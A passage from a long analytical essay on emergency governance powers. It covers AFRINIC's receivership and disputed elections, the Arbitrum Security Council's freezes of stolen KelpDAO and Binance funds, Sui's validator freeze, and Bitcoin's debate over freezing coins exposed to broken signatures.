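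A week later Cloud Innovation got an order freezing AFRINIC's bank accounts, for up to 50 million dollars according to Techweez's *Afrinet Internet Registry Placed Under Receivership* (2023). The order lasted until 15 October. Cloud Innovation also tried to have a court seize the 6.9 million addresses AFRINIC had not yet given out, but failed within four days. It was also claiming 1.8 billion dollars in compensation. AFRINIC's current board puts the legal costs of the whole dispute at millions of dollars.

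By about 2022 AFRINIC no longer had a functioning board. It needed to elect a new one, but nobody had undisputed authority to hold the election. In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius, at Cloud Innovation's request, appointed a receiver to preserve the business and organise the election. AFRINIC's appeal failed in October 2024. According to Wilberforce Chambers, a set of London barristers, Cloud Innovation successfully argued that the receiver should stay because AFRINIC had no lawfully appointed director. By then that argument was reasonable, whoever was to blame for the lack of directors.

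AFRINIC had no reserve power, meaning a power used only when the normal procedure fails. If its rules had let an independent body appoint temporary directors, or had kept the old directors in office until an election, it would have had less need for a receiver. Cloud Innovation could have challenged those appointments too, but AFRINIC would have had someone to run it in the meantime.

### Eight hundred powers of attorney

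The receiver, by then Gowtamsingh Dabee, called an election for June 2025. Before the vote, ICANN and an association of internet providers each objected in court. Both were worried about Cloud Innovation's influence, partly because the Mauritian companies registry had mistakenly recorded it as a full company member. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025), this status in effect gave the company a place in AFRINIC's governing body. The court dismissed both objections on 19 June and let the election go ahead.

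On 23 June people arrived at the polling place with more than 800 powers of attorney, documents that authorised them to vote on behalf of other members. AFRINIC had fewer than 2,400 members, according to ISPA (2025), South Africa's association of internet providers. One member's representative came to vote and learned that somebody had already cast the member's vote, using a power of attorney the member had never given. The chair of the nominations committee suspended the election that day, and Dabee annulled it two days later.

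AFRINIC's bylaws allowed a member to act as proxy for at most five others, as Lindqvist (2025), who had succeeded Marby at ICANN, pointed out to the receiver. Under that limit, casting 800 proxy votes would have required 160 different members. The limit was of little use if a person could present a power of attorney instead and not have it counted as a proxy.

The holders of the documents also complained. BTW Media, an outlet that favours Cloud Innovation, quotes Number Resource Limited in *AFRINIC election suspended* as saying that it had cast only about 20% of its votes when the election was suspended, and that the concern was about a single vote. If most of the documents were genuine, hundreds of members lost their votes because of a few false ones. Lindqvist (2025) replied in July that the receiver had published no findings on how many were false. Without those findings, annulment was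 hard to avoid, since nobody could tell whether the fraud had changed the result.

For the repeat election, Dabee banned proxies and powers of attorney altogether. Under the new procedure, described in ISPA's *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025), each member named one voter on a form, and AFRINIC notified all of that member's contacts so that they could object. AFRINIC then published the list of voters. Members voted online from 10 to 12 September and elected eight directors.

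AFRINIC called the September turnout unprecedentedly high, but CircleID's *AFRINIC Finally Elects a New Board* puts it at just over 500 of 2,430 members (about 21%). The 800 powers of attorney in June would have outnumbered everyone who voted in September. As on Steem, someone who collects the votes of people who don't normally vote can win with far less than a majority. Every candidate whom ISPA had recommended in June won a seat, so the winning side was well organised too, but its supporters had to cast their own votes, and other members could check who was voting.

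### Who came to AFRINIC's help

In July 2025, between the two elections, Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC, arguing that the registry was beyond repair. BTW Media reported that the company proposed having RIPE NCC or ARIN, the North American registry, take over AFRINIC's work. This would at least have given African networks a registry with a functioning board. ISPA feared that liquidation would tie up the unassigned addresses in court and force African operators to lease from brokers at higher cost.

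ICANN and the other four registries could do little directly, because they could not appoint a director or stop a lawsuit. ICANN wrote to the receiver, raised the possibility of a formal review of AFRINIC and applied on 24 July to join the case. The heads of the other registries sent a joint NRO letter to the Mauritian government, saying they hoped AFRINIC would get a board with enough members to act.

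The Mauritian government had more power to act. On 18 July the prime minister placed AFRINIC under a special legal status that protected it from dissolution during an official investigation. But in August Cloud Innovation obtained a temporary order against the investigation.

ICANN had to wait almost ten months for permission to join the case. AFRINIC (2026) announced on 15 May that the court had granted permission the day before and had also issued a temporary order against Cloud Innovation over claims that the court had approved the leasing of AFRINIC's addresses. CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived* welcomed ICANN's entry, arguing that a registry's function is "systemic" even if the registry is a local company. AFRINIC's function is systemic, but this does not give ICANN authority over a Mauritian court.

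AFRINIC has recovered a good deal since the election. It is issuing addresses again, and its region has elected representatives to the global council on address policy. *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* (Tredger, 2026) reports on a policy meeting held in that city in November 2026. But the receiver, who applied in October 2025 to be released, was still in the role more than a year later.

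Even AFRINIC's membership is in dispute. In October 2026 Cloud Innovation appeared as a member on Mauritius's official companies register, a status that can carry the right to vote and appoint directors. *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that the company relies on a court order of 11 June 2025, while AFRINIC cites an oral ruling eight days later that described the company as "simply a resource member". The receiver has demanded that the registrar remove the entry.

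### Refusing to act and being unable to

ICANN left .ru in place and AFRINIC left Cloud Innovation's addresses in place, but only ICANN chose to. Marby could give reasons for the choice, critics could answer them, and ICANN's community could have changed the policy if it disagreed. Nobody at AFRINIC decided that Cloud Innovation should keep its addresses. The company kept them because each new case caused more delay, which worked to its advantage.

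Having few powers helped ICANN resist pressure, since a government gains little by lobbying a body whose rules don't let it grant the request. But it made AFRINIC easier to attack, because AFRINIC's opponent wanted it to do nothing. A power to appoint temporary directors would have helped AFRINIC without giving it any new power over the networks it serves. A body can therefore have limited power over others and still be able to keep itself running.

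AFRINIC's staff kept the registry working throughout, and operators went on using its records. This spared African networks a sudden breakdown, but it also meant that the disruption was never severe enough to force a settlement. The petition to dissolve AFRINIC is expected back in court in February 2027. If it succeeds, a liquidator will control the company and its database, but no court in Mauritius can make network operators worldwide rely on the liquidator's records. The operators would have to agree on whose records to use, and would probably choose whichever registry ICANN and the other four regional registries recognised.

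## Emergency councils and the stolen funds of 2025 and 2026

Arbitrum, a blockchain network, has a strong reserve power, which AFRINIC lacked when it lost its board. The network processes transactions cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Holders of its governance token, ARB, are known collectively as Arbitrum DAO and vote on rule changes, mostly through delegates. Because a vote takes weeks, they also elect a 12-member Security Council, any nine of whose members can change the network's core programs immediately. Any four can block such a change by refusing to sign.

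In April and October 2026 the council used this power to take stolen coins away from thieves.

### Moving coins without the owner's key

On Saturday 18 April 2026 a thief took 116,500 rsETH, worth about 292 million dollars, from KelpDAO, a service that issues this token to people who deposit ether. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) explains that KelpDAO relied on a single verifier to confirm that messages from other blockchains were genuine. LayerZero, which supplied the messaging software, blamed KelpDAO for using only one verifier, and KelpDAO replied that this was LayerZero's default setting. LayerZero suspected Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. On 20 April, one address on Arbitrum held about 71 million dollars' worth of ether linked to the theft.

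The council's post, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes how it took that ether. The council used the inbox contract, a program on Ethereum that passes messages into Arbitrum. Normally a message counts as coming from an address only if the owner of that address sent it.

1. The council replaced the inbox contract with a version that had one extra function, which could send a message in the name of any address.
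2. It used the function to send a message in the thief's name, transferring 30,765.67 ether to a holding address.
3. It put the original contract back.

All three steps were part of one transaction, so either all would happen or none would, and nobody else had a chance to use the new function.

On Ethereum itself, moving ether without its owner's signature would take a hard fork, which node owners could refuse. Arbitrum's nodes accept whatever the inbox contract passes to them, so they carried out the transfer automatically. An objector could copy Arbitrum's software and records and start a rival network, but the ether that backs the balances on Arbitrum is locked in contracts on Ethereum, and the copy would have no claim to it. The council therefore needed only nine signatures, and the transfer did not depend on what anyone else expected to happen.

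The post gives the time of the freeze as 11:26 pm Eastern Time on 21 April, but The Block had already published its report at 12:26 am that day. The freeze must have happened at 11:26 pm on 20 April. It was already 21 April in UTC, which probably explains the error.

So the freeze came between two and three days after the theft. Robby Greenfield, who wrote one of the longest replies to the post, thought the council had acted within hours. Another reply suggested that the community should reconsider the council's threshold or its monitoring if the delay turned out to be days. The frozen ether was worth about a quarter of what the thief had taken. But a vote would have taken about seven weeks, and the thief would very likely have moved the ether by then.

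The council announced that only a further action by Arbitrum's voters could release the ether. This is a promise more than a technical limit, because nine members could repeat the same three steps in the name of the holding address and send the ether wherever they liked. Steem's users had relied on a similar promise, also not enforced by code, when Steemit said it would never vote with its coins. The council's promise is safer in one respect, because nobody can buy the seats outright.

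### Creditors of North Korea claim the ether

On 25 April Aave Labs and several partners proposed giving the ether to DeFi United, a joint effort to repay the theft's victims. Aave is a lending service on which the thief had put up rsETH as collateral. The theft also affected Aave's users, and delegates pointed out that some were paying more interest every day the ether stayed frozen. The proposal passed a non-binding preliminary vote with 90.96% support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

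While that vote was still open, the lawyer Charlie Gerstein posted in the forum thread, *[Constitutional] AIP*. Gerstein's clients had won American court judgments against North Korea between 2010 and 2016 but had never collected the money. The judgments totalled about 877 million dollars before interest, more than twelve times the value of the frozen ether. A New York court had authorised Gerstein to serve Arbitrum DAO with a notice forbidding it to move the ether, on the ground that North Korea had an interest in it.

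The delegates answered that a thief doesn't own what he steals. If Lazarus took the coins, they still belonged to the depositors, and using them to pay North Korea's debts would make one group of victims compensate another. This seems the better argument, although the creditors had waited a long time for money that courts had already awarded them. The creditors' claim also rested on the same identification that the council had relied on. The council said it had acted with law enforcement's input on the thief's identity. According to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, Gerstein's firm argued that the public attribution to Lazarus made the ether North Korean property.

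The creditors could make this claim only because of the freeze. While the thief held the key, they had nobody to serve with papers. Afterwards the funds were at a known address, and an organisation could decide what happened to them. Outsiders have less reason to press a body with few powers, as ICANN found with Ukraine's request. Arbitrum's power to move coins led to a court case within two weeks of its first use against a thief.

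The notice also worried the delegates. One abstained in the preliminary vote because of the legal risk. Several others objected that the proposal protected the Arbitrum Foundation and the council's members against legal claims but did not clearly protect the delegates, who would approve the transfer.

Aave LLC, the American arm of Aave Labs, asked the court on 4 May to lift the notice. On 8 May the judge allowed a compromise under which Arbitrum's voters could send the ether to a wallet that Aave LLC controlled, and nobody would breach the notice by voting or taking part. The restriction would still apply after the transfer, so Aave LLC could not spend the ether without the court's permission. The order did not decide the creditors' claim.

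Delegates then argued over the binding vote. One noticed that the transaction would send 0.05 ether less than the proposal promised, and worried about explaining this to a judge. The difference, about a hundred dollars, was to pay the transaction fee. Another asked why Arbitrum should hand the money to a company that was "much easier" to control and sue. The governance team of L2BEAT, a research group that monitors networks built on Ethereum, voted in favour. In the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread, it wrote that the court had not forced the DAO to do anything, so the vote set no worrying precedent.

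L2BEAT was right that the judge permitted the transfer but did not order it. But the original plan was to send the ether to a wallet jointly controlled by four organisations, and the proposal changed the recipient to fit the court's order. The revised transfer was the only lawful way to put the ether back in use, so voters could either approve it or leave the ether frozen.

### The Binance theft: who could freeze what

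On 29 October 2026 an attacker emptied several of Binance's hot wallets, the internet-connected accounts from which the exchange pays withdrawals. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Elliptic put the loss at 6.43 billion dollars and estimated that about 44% of it had been frozen. The loss was about four times that of the Bybit theft of 2025. The attacker took many different coins, so the theft shows how several systems with different emergency powers responded to the same event.

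| Stolen asset | Who could act | What they froze | Time after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | Tether, its issuer | At least $1.567 billion of $1.768 billion | First freezes within an hour |
| USDC | Circle, its issuer | About $800 million of $823 million | Within an hour |
| Ether and ARB on Arbitrum | Nine of 12 council members | 8,426 ether and 74.56 million ARB, about $30 million | Three to four hours |
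| Bitcoin, and ether on Ethereum itself | No issuer or council | Nothing at the source | – |

Tether and Circle issue stablecoins, tokens meant to always be worth one dollar. Each company can blacklist an address in its token's program without outside approval, which stops the tokens at that address from moving. By 5:15 pm Eastern Time, less than an hour after the attack, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, was thanking both companies. Tether had frozen about $971 million by then and went on to freeze more. The amounts in the table come from *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* (White, 2026), written on the evening of the theft.

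The Arbitrum council acted at 8:08 pm. Some reports give the date as 30 October because it was already morning in Asia. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) says the council used the same method as in April. The second freeze took hours, compared with days for the first, probably in part because the council already knew what to do.

THORChain, a network where users can swap coins between blockchains without an account, took the opposite approach. The FBI sought a halt, but one of THORChain's co-founders opposed it. In November, the attacker used THORChain to escape the freezes by swapping about 80% of the stolen SOL, the Solana blockchain's coin, for bitcoin, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese report.

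The FBI would probably not have asked for a halt if nobody could carry one out, so this looks like a refusal, like ICANN's over .ru, rather than paralysis like AFRINIC's. The refusal had some justification, because a halt would have stopped everyone's swaps, whereas Tether and the Arbitrum council could single out the attacker's addresses. But the harm was more direct than in ICANN's case, because while THORChain stayed open, it helped the thief swap coins that somebody might have frozen for coins that nobody could freeze.

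Bitcoin has no issuer that can blacklist addresses, and neither does ether on Ethereum itself. Taking back stolen coins would require overriding the blockchain's rules, which Ethereum's developers had rejected after the Bybit theft. Investigators can still wait for a thief to send the coins to an exchange or swap them for a stablecoin. On the first evening, White estimated that the attacker still controlled $1.5 billion to $3 billion, a wide range because nobody was sure whether $1.4 billion in bitcoin belonged to the attacker or to Binance. According to Elliptic's later figures, about $3.6 billion escaped the freezes.

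The two companies accounted for more than 80% of the frozen money and the Arbitrum council for about 1%. Yet *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) treated the council's action, not the companies', as a test of decentralisation. That makes some sense, since nobody expects a company's own token to be beyond its control. But that control also means that most of the emergency power in these systems belongs to private firms that hold no elections and need no vote to release what they freeze. They don't use this power only against thieves. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) lists a case in which World Liberty Financial, another issuer, blacklisted $107 million worth of its tokens held by Justin Sun, the buyer of Steemit.

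### Binance asks for the coins back

Tether and Circle can release coins by a company decision or a court order, but Binance had to ask the voters to release the coins on Arbitrum. On 5 November it posted a proposal on Arbitrum's forum titled "Approve Release of Frozen ETH and ARB". The proposal was to use the council's method again to send the coins to an address that Binance would name. Binance said it had covered its customers' losses from its own funds and would use the coins to recover part of the cost.

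Binance had evidently studied what went wrong in May. Three of its companies offered to cover any legal claims against the Arbitrum Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. 品傳媒 reports that the offer had no upper limit, that New York law would govern it, and that the parties had to sign the agreements before the binding vote. Binance also promised to pause if a court restricted the transfer. The offer again did not cover the delegates, who had complained in May that they were unprotected.

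Goverland (2026), a site for following such votes, sets out the stages of a release proposal on Arbitrum:

- one week of discussion on the forum
- one week for a preliminary vote
- three days' notice before the binding vote
- 14 days of voting, or up to 16 if the vote reaches its quorum late
- eight days' wait on Arbitrum
- about a week for the result to reach Ethereum
- three more days' wait on Ethereum

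That comes to about 49 days. The waits at the end give people who object time to withdraw their money before a decision takes effect. An emergency action skips every step, including these waits.

The quorum for this kind of vote is half of the tokens that holders have delegated, with a minimum of 150 million and a maximum of 450 million. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour by 2 December, against a quorum of 150 million. Because the quorum was at its minimum, holders can have delegated at most 300 million tokens. The votes in favour were therefore more than half of all possible votes, so opponents could no longer outvote them in the two days before the vote was due to close. The coins still couldn't move before 22 December.

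While the voters deliberated, nobody could sell the frozen ether, and it lost about 6 million dollars in value. It was worth about 19 million on 2 November, when ether traded at 2,254 dollars, and about 13 million on 3 December, when the price was 1,579 dollars.

The frozen 74.56 million ARB equal almost half of the votes needed for a quorum. If Binance gets them back, it will hold a large share of the votes on Arbitrum's future, including in elections to the council. There is no evidence that it plans to vote with them, but in 2020 it used coins it held to sway a vote on Steem.

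Courts were involved this time too. In mid-November an American court authorised the seizure or restraint of more than 1.2 billion dollars of the stolen assets, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026). Varghese's *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* reports that Binance won a freezing order for 6.5 billion dollars there. Eighteen companies, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, had to keep the stolen tokens locked, according to Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions* (2026). On 1 December the Abu Dhabi court approved a six-week deadline for holders to hand over the assets. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) lists the Arbitrum Foundation among the parties affected.

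A company like Circle can obey such an order by changing its blacklist, but the Arbitrum Foundation can't obey one because it does not control the holding address. If the voters had refused Binance's request, the court would have had to decide whether to punish the foundation for other people's votes or pursue the council's members, who could move the coins but had promised not to. The voters supported the transfer, so nobody has yet had to answer that question.

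### Sui's validators freeze first and vote later

Sui, a separate blockchain, handled a large theft in May 2025 with no council of this kind. After someone stole from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, the validators froze $162 million of the stolen coins. Elem and Talmon explain that the validators used a list of addresses that the software can load while running. Validators that load the list refuse transactions from those addresses. Checking a transaction's sender takes almost no computing, so this method avoided the flaw that ended the 2016 plan to freeze The DAO's ether.

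A freeze of this kind lasts only while enough validators keep refusing transactions from the frozen addresses, and it does not return any money to the victims. Sui held a separate vote, weighted by stake, on whether to recover the money, and 90.9% of the stake voted in favor.

As on Arbitrum, a small group first stopped the thief, and a wider one then decided what to do with the money. But Sui's validators were voting on a freeze they had imposed themselves, and they would also carry out the recovery. People who stake their coins through a validator can switch to another if they dislike how it votes, which gives them some influence, but switching takes effort and few people follow such votes closely. On Arbitrum, the voters and the council are at least formally separate, and the voters can replace the council.

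Powers like these are fairly common. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 can already freeze funds and another 19 could do so with small changes.

### Is a council better than improvising?

The case for a council is that people know in advance who will act. In 2013 Bitcoin's users depended on whoever was in a chat channel, and in 2020 Steem's producers prepared their freeze of Sun's coins in private. By contrast, Arbitrum's voters had elected the council, its threshold was public, and it explained its actions shortly afterwards. One forum commenter called it "a feature WE ALL KNOW ABOUT". Another saw the April freeze as a working middle path between slow votes and an administrator with unlimited power, because the council stopped the thief and let the voters decide what to do with the money.

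Speed also matters. Greenfield compared the council with Aave, whose voters could not change its lending rules quickly enough after the KelpDAO theft, when about 8 billion dollars was at risk. A narrow freeze also does little harm to other users. In a study of 705 thefts and similar incidents, Elem and Talmon found that measures aimed at single accounts or features contained the damage at least as well as broader shutdowns, and were slightly faster at the median.

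But calling the council "bounded" claims more than the record supports. Elem and Talmon borrow four limits on emergency powers from constitutional law, and the council meets them unevenly:

- **Last resort.** A vote would have come weeks too late in both cases, so this one is easy to grant.
- **Proportionality.** The council moved the thieves' coins and touched nobody else's.
- **Legality.** The council had the authority to change contracts, but several people replying in April pointed out that no published rule said when it could use that authority to take someone's coins. The thief had not attacked Arbitrum itself, either. The council was helping the victims of another project.
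- **Purpose.** Nothing in the code confines the power to thefts. Greenfield noted that the council had shown it could act in the name of any address.

So the April freeze was partly improvised, and one reply argued that "Governance shouldn't rely on luck." The voters had already decided who could act and how many signatures it would take. But the council's members and advisers decided that night that a theft from KelpDAO was the kind of emergency that justified using that power, and Arbitrum's developers wrote the function specifically for this freeze.

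The lack of criteria is also unfair to smaller victims. Binance and KelpDAO got the attention of nine council members. Someone who loses $5,000 to a thief on Arbitrum can't expect the same, and can't find out how large a theft has to be before the council will act.

Critics say the freezes prove that Arbitrum was never decentralised, which is largely correct as a description. If decentralisation means that no small group can move a person's coins without her consent, Arbitrum did not have it before April, and the freeze only made this obvious. The council's defenders can reply that the power was never secret, but many people who knew that the council could upgrade contracts may not have realised that this let it send a transfer in their name.

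The freezes may still have been legitimate. People can knowingly accept a system in which nine elected members hold this power, just as they accept that Tether can blacklist an address. In Buterin's terms, the council can claim legitimacy from process, because voters elected it, and from performance, because it got money back from thieves. The large majorities for releasing the coins are weaker evidence of acceptance than they look, because those voters were deciding what to do with coins the council had already taken, and hardly anyone would vote to leave stolen money frozen for ever.

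Arbitrum's users also have less power to reject the council's decision than Ethereum's users had to reject the DAO fork. People who opposed the fork could stay on Ethereum Classic. Arbitrum's users can vote for different council members or withdraw their money, but they can't keep a version of Arbitrum in which the transfer did not happen. The council ought therefore to meet a higher standard than developers whose software users can refuse to install.

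Another danger is that the power becomes routine. Elem and Talmon give the example of Israel, which has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Two freezes in about six months don't prove such a trend, and both involved plain thefts. But each success makes the next request harder to refuse. After October, the council can't easily tell a victim or a government that taking coins from a named address is impossible or unheard of.

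After the KelpDAO dispute, one delegate asked for a standing policy on coins that the council freezes. A policy could specify what evidence the council needs, who may ask it to act, and how soon a vote must follow. The code could also give the council a function that can only move coins to a holding address, so that any other transfer would need a vote. But the council would still have the broader power to rewrite contracts. It holds that power so that it can repair unforeseen faults, and limiting the power to known emergencies would leave the network without a remedy for those faults.

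## Bitcoin and weakened signatures: whether to freeze coins to save them, 2025–2026

Bitcoin has no council that can step in during an emergency. In 2025 and 2026, its users were arguing about a possible emergency they foresaw, in which the mathematics that stops people from spending each other's coins could fail and let thieves take millions of them. Some developers want to freeze those coins before that happens. The argument became more urgent in December 2026, when American officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography in everyday use.

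### What a signature proves

Owning a bitcoin means being able to sign for it. A payment works like this:

1. The owner's wallet picks an enormous random number, the private key, and keeps it secret.
2. The wallet calculates a public key by taking an agreed point on a curve and adding it to itself as many times as the private key indicates. Shortcuts make this almost instant, but nobody has published a practical way to work backwards from the result to the private key.
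3. When the owner spends the coin, the wallet combines the private key with the details of the payment to produce a signature.
4. Every node checks the signature against the public key. The check shows that the signer had the private key, without revealing it.

This method is a form of elliptic curve cryptography. Nodes accept a valid signature as the only proof of ownership, so anyone who could derive the private key from a public key could sign as the owner and steal the coins without breaking any of the protocol's rules.

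Until December 2026, most of the worry was about quantum computers, because a large enough one could reverse the second step. C++ Alliance's *bitcoin core reform agenda*, which argues for changing how Bitcoin's developers work, reports that a Google paper of March 2026 cut the estimate of the hardware needed from about 9 million qubits (a quantum computer's basic units) to fewer than 500,000. It also cites surveys in which experts put the chance of such a machine within ten years at 28% to 49%.

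An attacker needs a coin's public key, which isn't always visible. Many addresses contain only a hash of the key, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct it. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Hash-Based Signatures for Bitcoin's Post-Quantum Future* pointed out that Bitcoin has been able to hide keys this way "since day one". But the owner has to reveal the key to spend the coins. If she receives two payments of five coins at the same address and spends one payment, her key is on the public ledger and the other five coins are exposed. Many of the earliest coins never had this protection, because the software paid mining rewards directly to a public key.

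C++ Alliance puts the number of exposed coins at about 6.7 million, almost a third of the 21 million that can ever exist. EconoTimes' *AnchorWatch CEO Opposes Freezing Satoshi-Linked Bitcoin During Quantum Upgrade Debate* (2026) puts the early coins attributed to Satoshi Nakamoto at about 1.1 million. At the price on 5 December 2026, those alone were worth about 49 billion dollars.

Owners can protect exposed coins by sending them to a new address whose key is still hidden, and some have started to. EconoTimes reported that the number of coins at exposed addresses fell by 3.7% in one week in early December. If Bitcoin adopts a new kind of signature, owners will be able to move their coins to addresses that use it. But every move needs a signature from the old key, so nobody can move coins whose key has been lost, for example on a discarded hard drive. Once the signature scheme fails, a thief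 could forge that signature and take the coins.

Nobody can count the lost coins, because on the ledger they look the same as coins whose owners have chosen not to spend them. It isn't publicly known whether Nakamoto is alive or still has the keys.

### The case for leaving the coins alone

The simplest policy is to offer a safer kind of address and do nothing about coins that aren't moved to it. Rob Hamilton, who runs the bitcoin insurance company AnchorWatch, favours "letting the coin sit", and wants to keep the morality and legality of changing the rules separate from worries about the price. *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026) reports that Michael Saylor of Strategy, a company that holds a lot of bitcoin, also rejects a freeze. Matt Cole, chief executive of Strive, thinks a freeze would lack broad consensus.

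Opponents call a freeze confiscation. Bitcoin's only property rule is that whoever can sign for a coin can spend it, and a freeze would cancel that rule for people who had done nothing wrong. An owner might miss the deadline because they were in prison or never heard about it. Bitcoin also lets people lock coins until a future date, so an owner who knew about the deadline and wanted to comply could be unable to move their coins in time. Opponents also argue that if users void coins once for a good reason, governments will propose other reasons to do it again.

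A freeze would technically be a soft fork, but it would be harder to ignore than SegWit, whose opponents could go on spending their coins as before. If an owner ignored a freeze, her node would still work, but miners would no longer accept her signature.

### The case for freezing them

BIP-361, a draft by Jameson Lopp and others, would retire the old signatures in phases, as TradingView's *Bitcoin Core developers prioritize post-quantum signature proposals by January* (2026) reports. It accompanies BIP-360, which describes a new type of address. A phased retirement could first block payments to old addresses and only later reject payments from them. Lopp has argued on the developers' mailing list against letting anyone with a quantum computer "recover" other people's coins.

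The main argument for a freeze is that doing nothing rewards thieves. If the signature scheme fails and the rules haven't changed, the exposed coins go to whoever breaks it first, who might be a criminal or a hostile state. The thief would then have a strong reason to sell, at the expense of everyone who still held bitcoin. Supporters of the DAO fork made much the same argument in 2016.

Answering the charge of confiscation by saying that nobody would receive the frozen coins doesn't help the owners. Suppose three million exposed coins are still in place at the deadline. The owners of two million have lost their keys, and the owners of the other million have their keys but missed the news. A freeze takes nothing from the first group, who couldn't spend their coins anyway, but the second group is certain to lose all of theirs. Without a freeze, the second group loses its coins only if an attacker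 comes. So a plain freeze can never leave these owners better off, however likely the attack is, and it protects everybody else at their expense.

That could still be justified, because the harm to everyone else might be large. Hamilton describes how attackers who had cracked the same keys might compete for influence over miners, possibly with bribes. If two thieves can both sign for a coin worth two million dollars, they will outbid each other in fees until most of the coin's value goes to the miner who records the payment. Miners would then have a reason to discard each other's blocks and collect the fee themselves, which would make ordinary payments in those blocks unreliable too. Hamilton opposes a freeze, but this scenario seems to strengthen the case for one.

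If users freeze the coins and the old signatures then hold for another 30 years, they will have taken coins from their owners for nothing. But if they wait for proof that the signatures have failed, the coins may already be gone. A thief might need some time to take Nakamoto's coins, though. Miners earned 50 coins a block in Bitcoin's early days, so if each reward went to a separate key, those coins are spread over about 22,000 keys, which the thief would have to break one by one.

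Some developers have therefore looked at tripwires. Someone would place coins where only a person who had broken the signature scheme could take them, and the freeze would start if those coins moved. This would spare owners a deadline based on guesswork, but a careful thief would leave those coins alone until he had stolen the others he wanted.

### Proving ownership afterwards

The third possibility is to freeze the coins but let owners recover them with some better proof. In April, Corallo (2026) began a mailing-list thread, *PQC*, by asking what the goal of the effort should be, and one of the disputes that followed was whether such a proof can exist. Erik Aronesty replied that people were talking past each other. He argued that only a private key can prove ownership, and that once attackers can calculate private keys, nobody can distinguish them from owners. He also thought that maximising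 the number of safe coins was the wrong goal if it weakened decentralisation and proof.

Aronesty is right about many of the oldest coins, but the claim is too strong for newer ones. Most modern wallets generate all their private keys from one secret, which the owner usually writes down as a list of 12 or 24 words. The wallet puts this secret through a hash function, which would not become reversible if elliptic curves failed. A thief could calculate the private key for one address but not the words behind it. The owner could therefore prove that she knew the words without revealing them.

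Another method works for coins whose public keys are still hidden. The owner first records a fingerprint of the payment she plans to make, and reveals her public key only after that record is safely in the ledger. A thief who then sees the key is too late, because he has no earlier record. In August, Brink (2026), which funds Bitcoin developers, listed several such projects under the name "rescue protocols", along with the tripwires.

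Recovery changes the argument about confiscation, because an owner who missed the deadline could get back frozen coins but not stolen ones. But the developers would have to build it in from the start. A rule that required the old signature plus an extra proof would only tighten today's rules, so it could be a soft fork. Adding recovery after a complete freeze would allow payments that nodes enforcing the freeze reject, which would require a hard fork.

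Recovery would not work for Nakamoto's coins, which predate this kind of wallet. Users would still have to choose between freezing those coins and leaving them to whoever could first forge the signatures needed to spend them.

### What the companies disclosed and what they kept back

On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, one of the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. A different warning two days later concerned methods already in use.

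The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, announced jointly with the country's cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". They added that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat", and urged the operators of national security systems to change their cryptography immediately (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

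The NSA had given operators a list of methods to look for, including all but two of the elliptic curves in common use. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the list covered curves with 256-bit keys but not RSA, an older method. The attack probably ran on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and nobody had mentioned progress in building quantum computers. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

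There are reasons to be careful with this inference. Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026) pointed out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so an algorithm left off its list isn't necessarily insecure. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reported that the methods to be removed included some used in cryptocurrencies, but that the NSA hadn't described any of them as broken or weakened. Bitcoin's curve has 256-bit keys, so Valsorda's reading would make it suspect, but it isn't one of the curves Valsorda names. No agency or company has said that Bitcoin's signatures are broken.

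Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and went further than Valsorda. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. But the NSA was still recommending RSA as a stopgap. On 3 December the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice research, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

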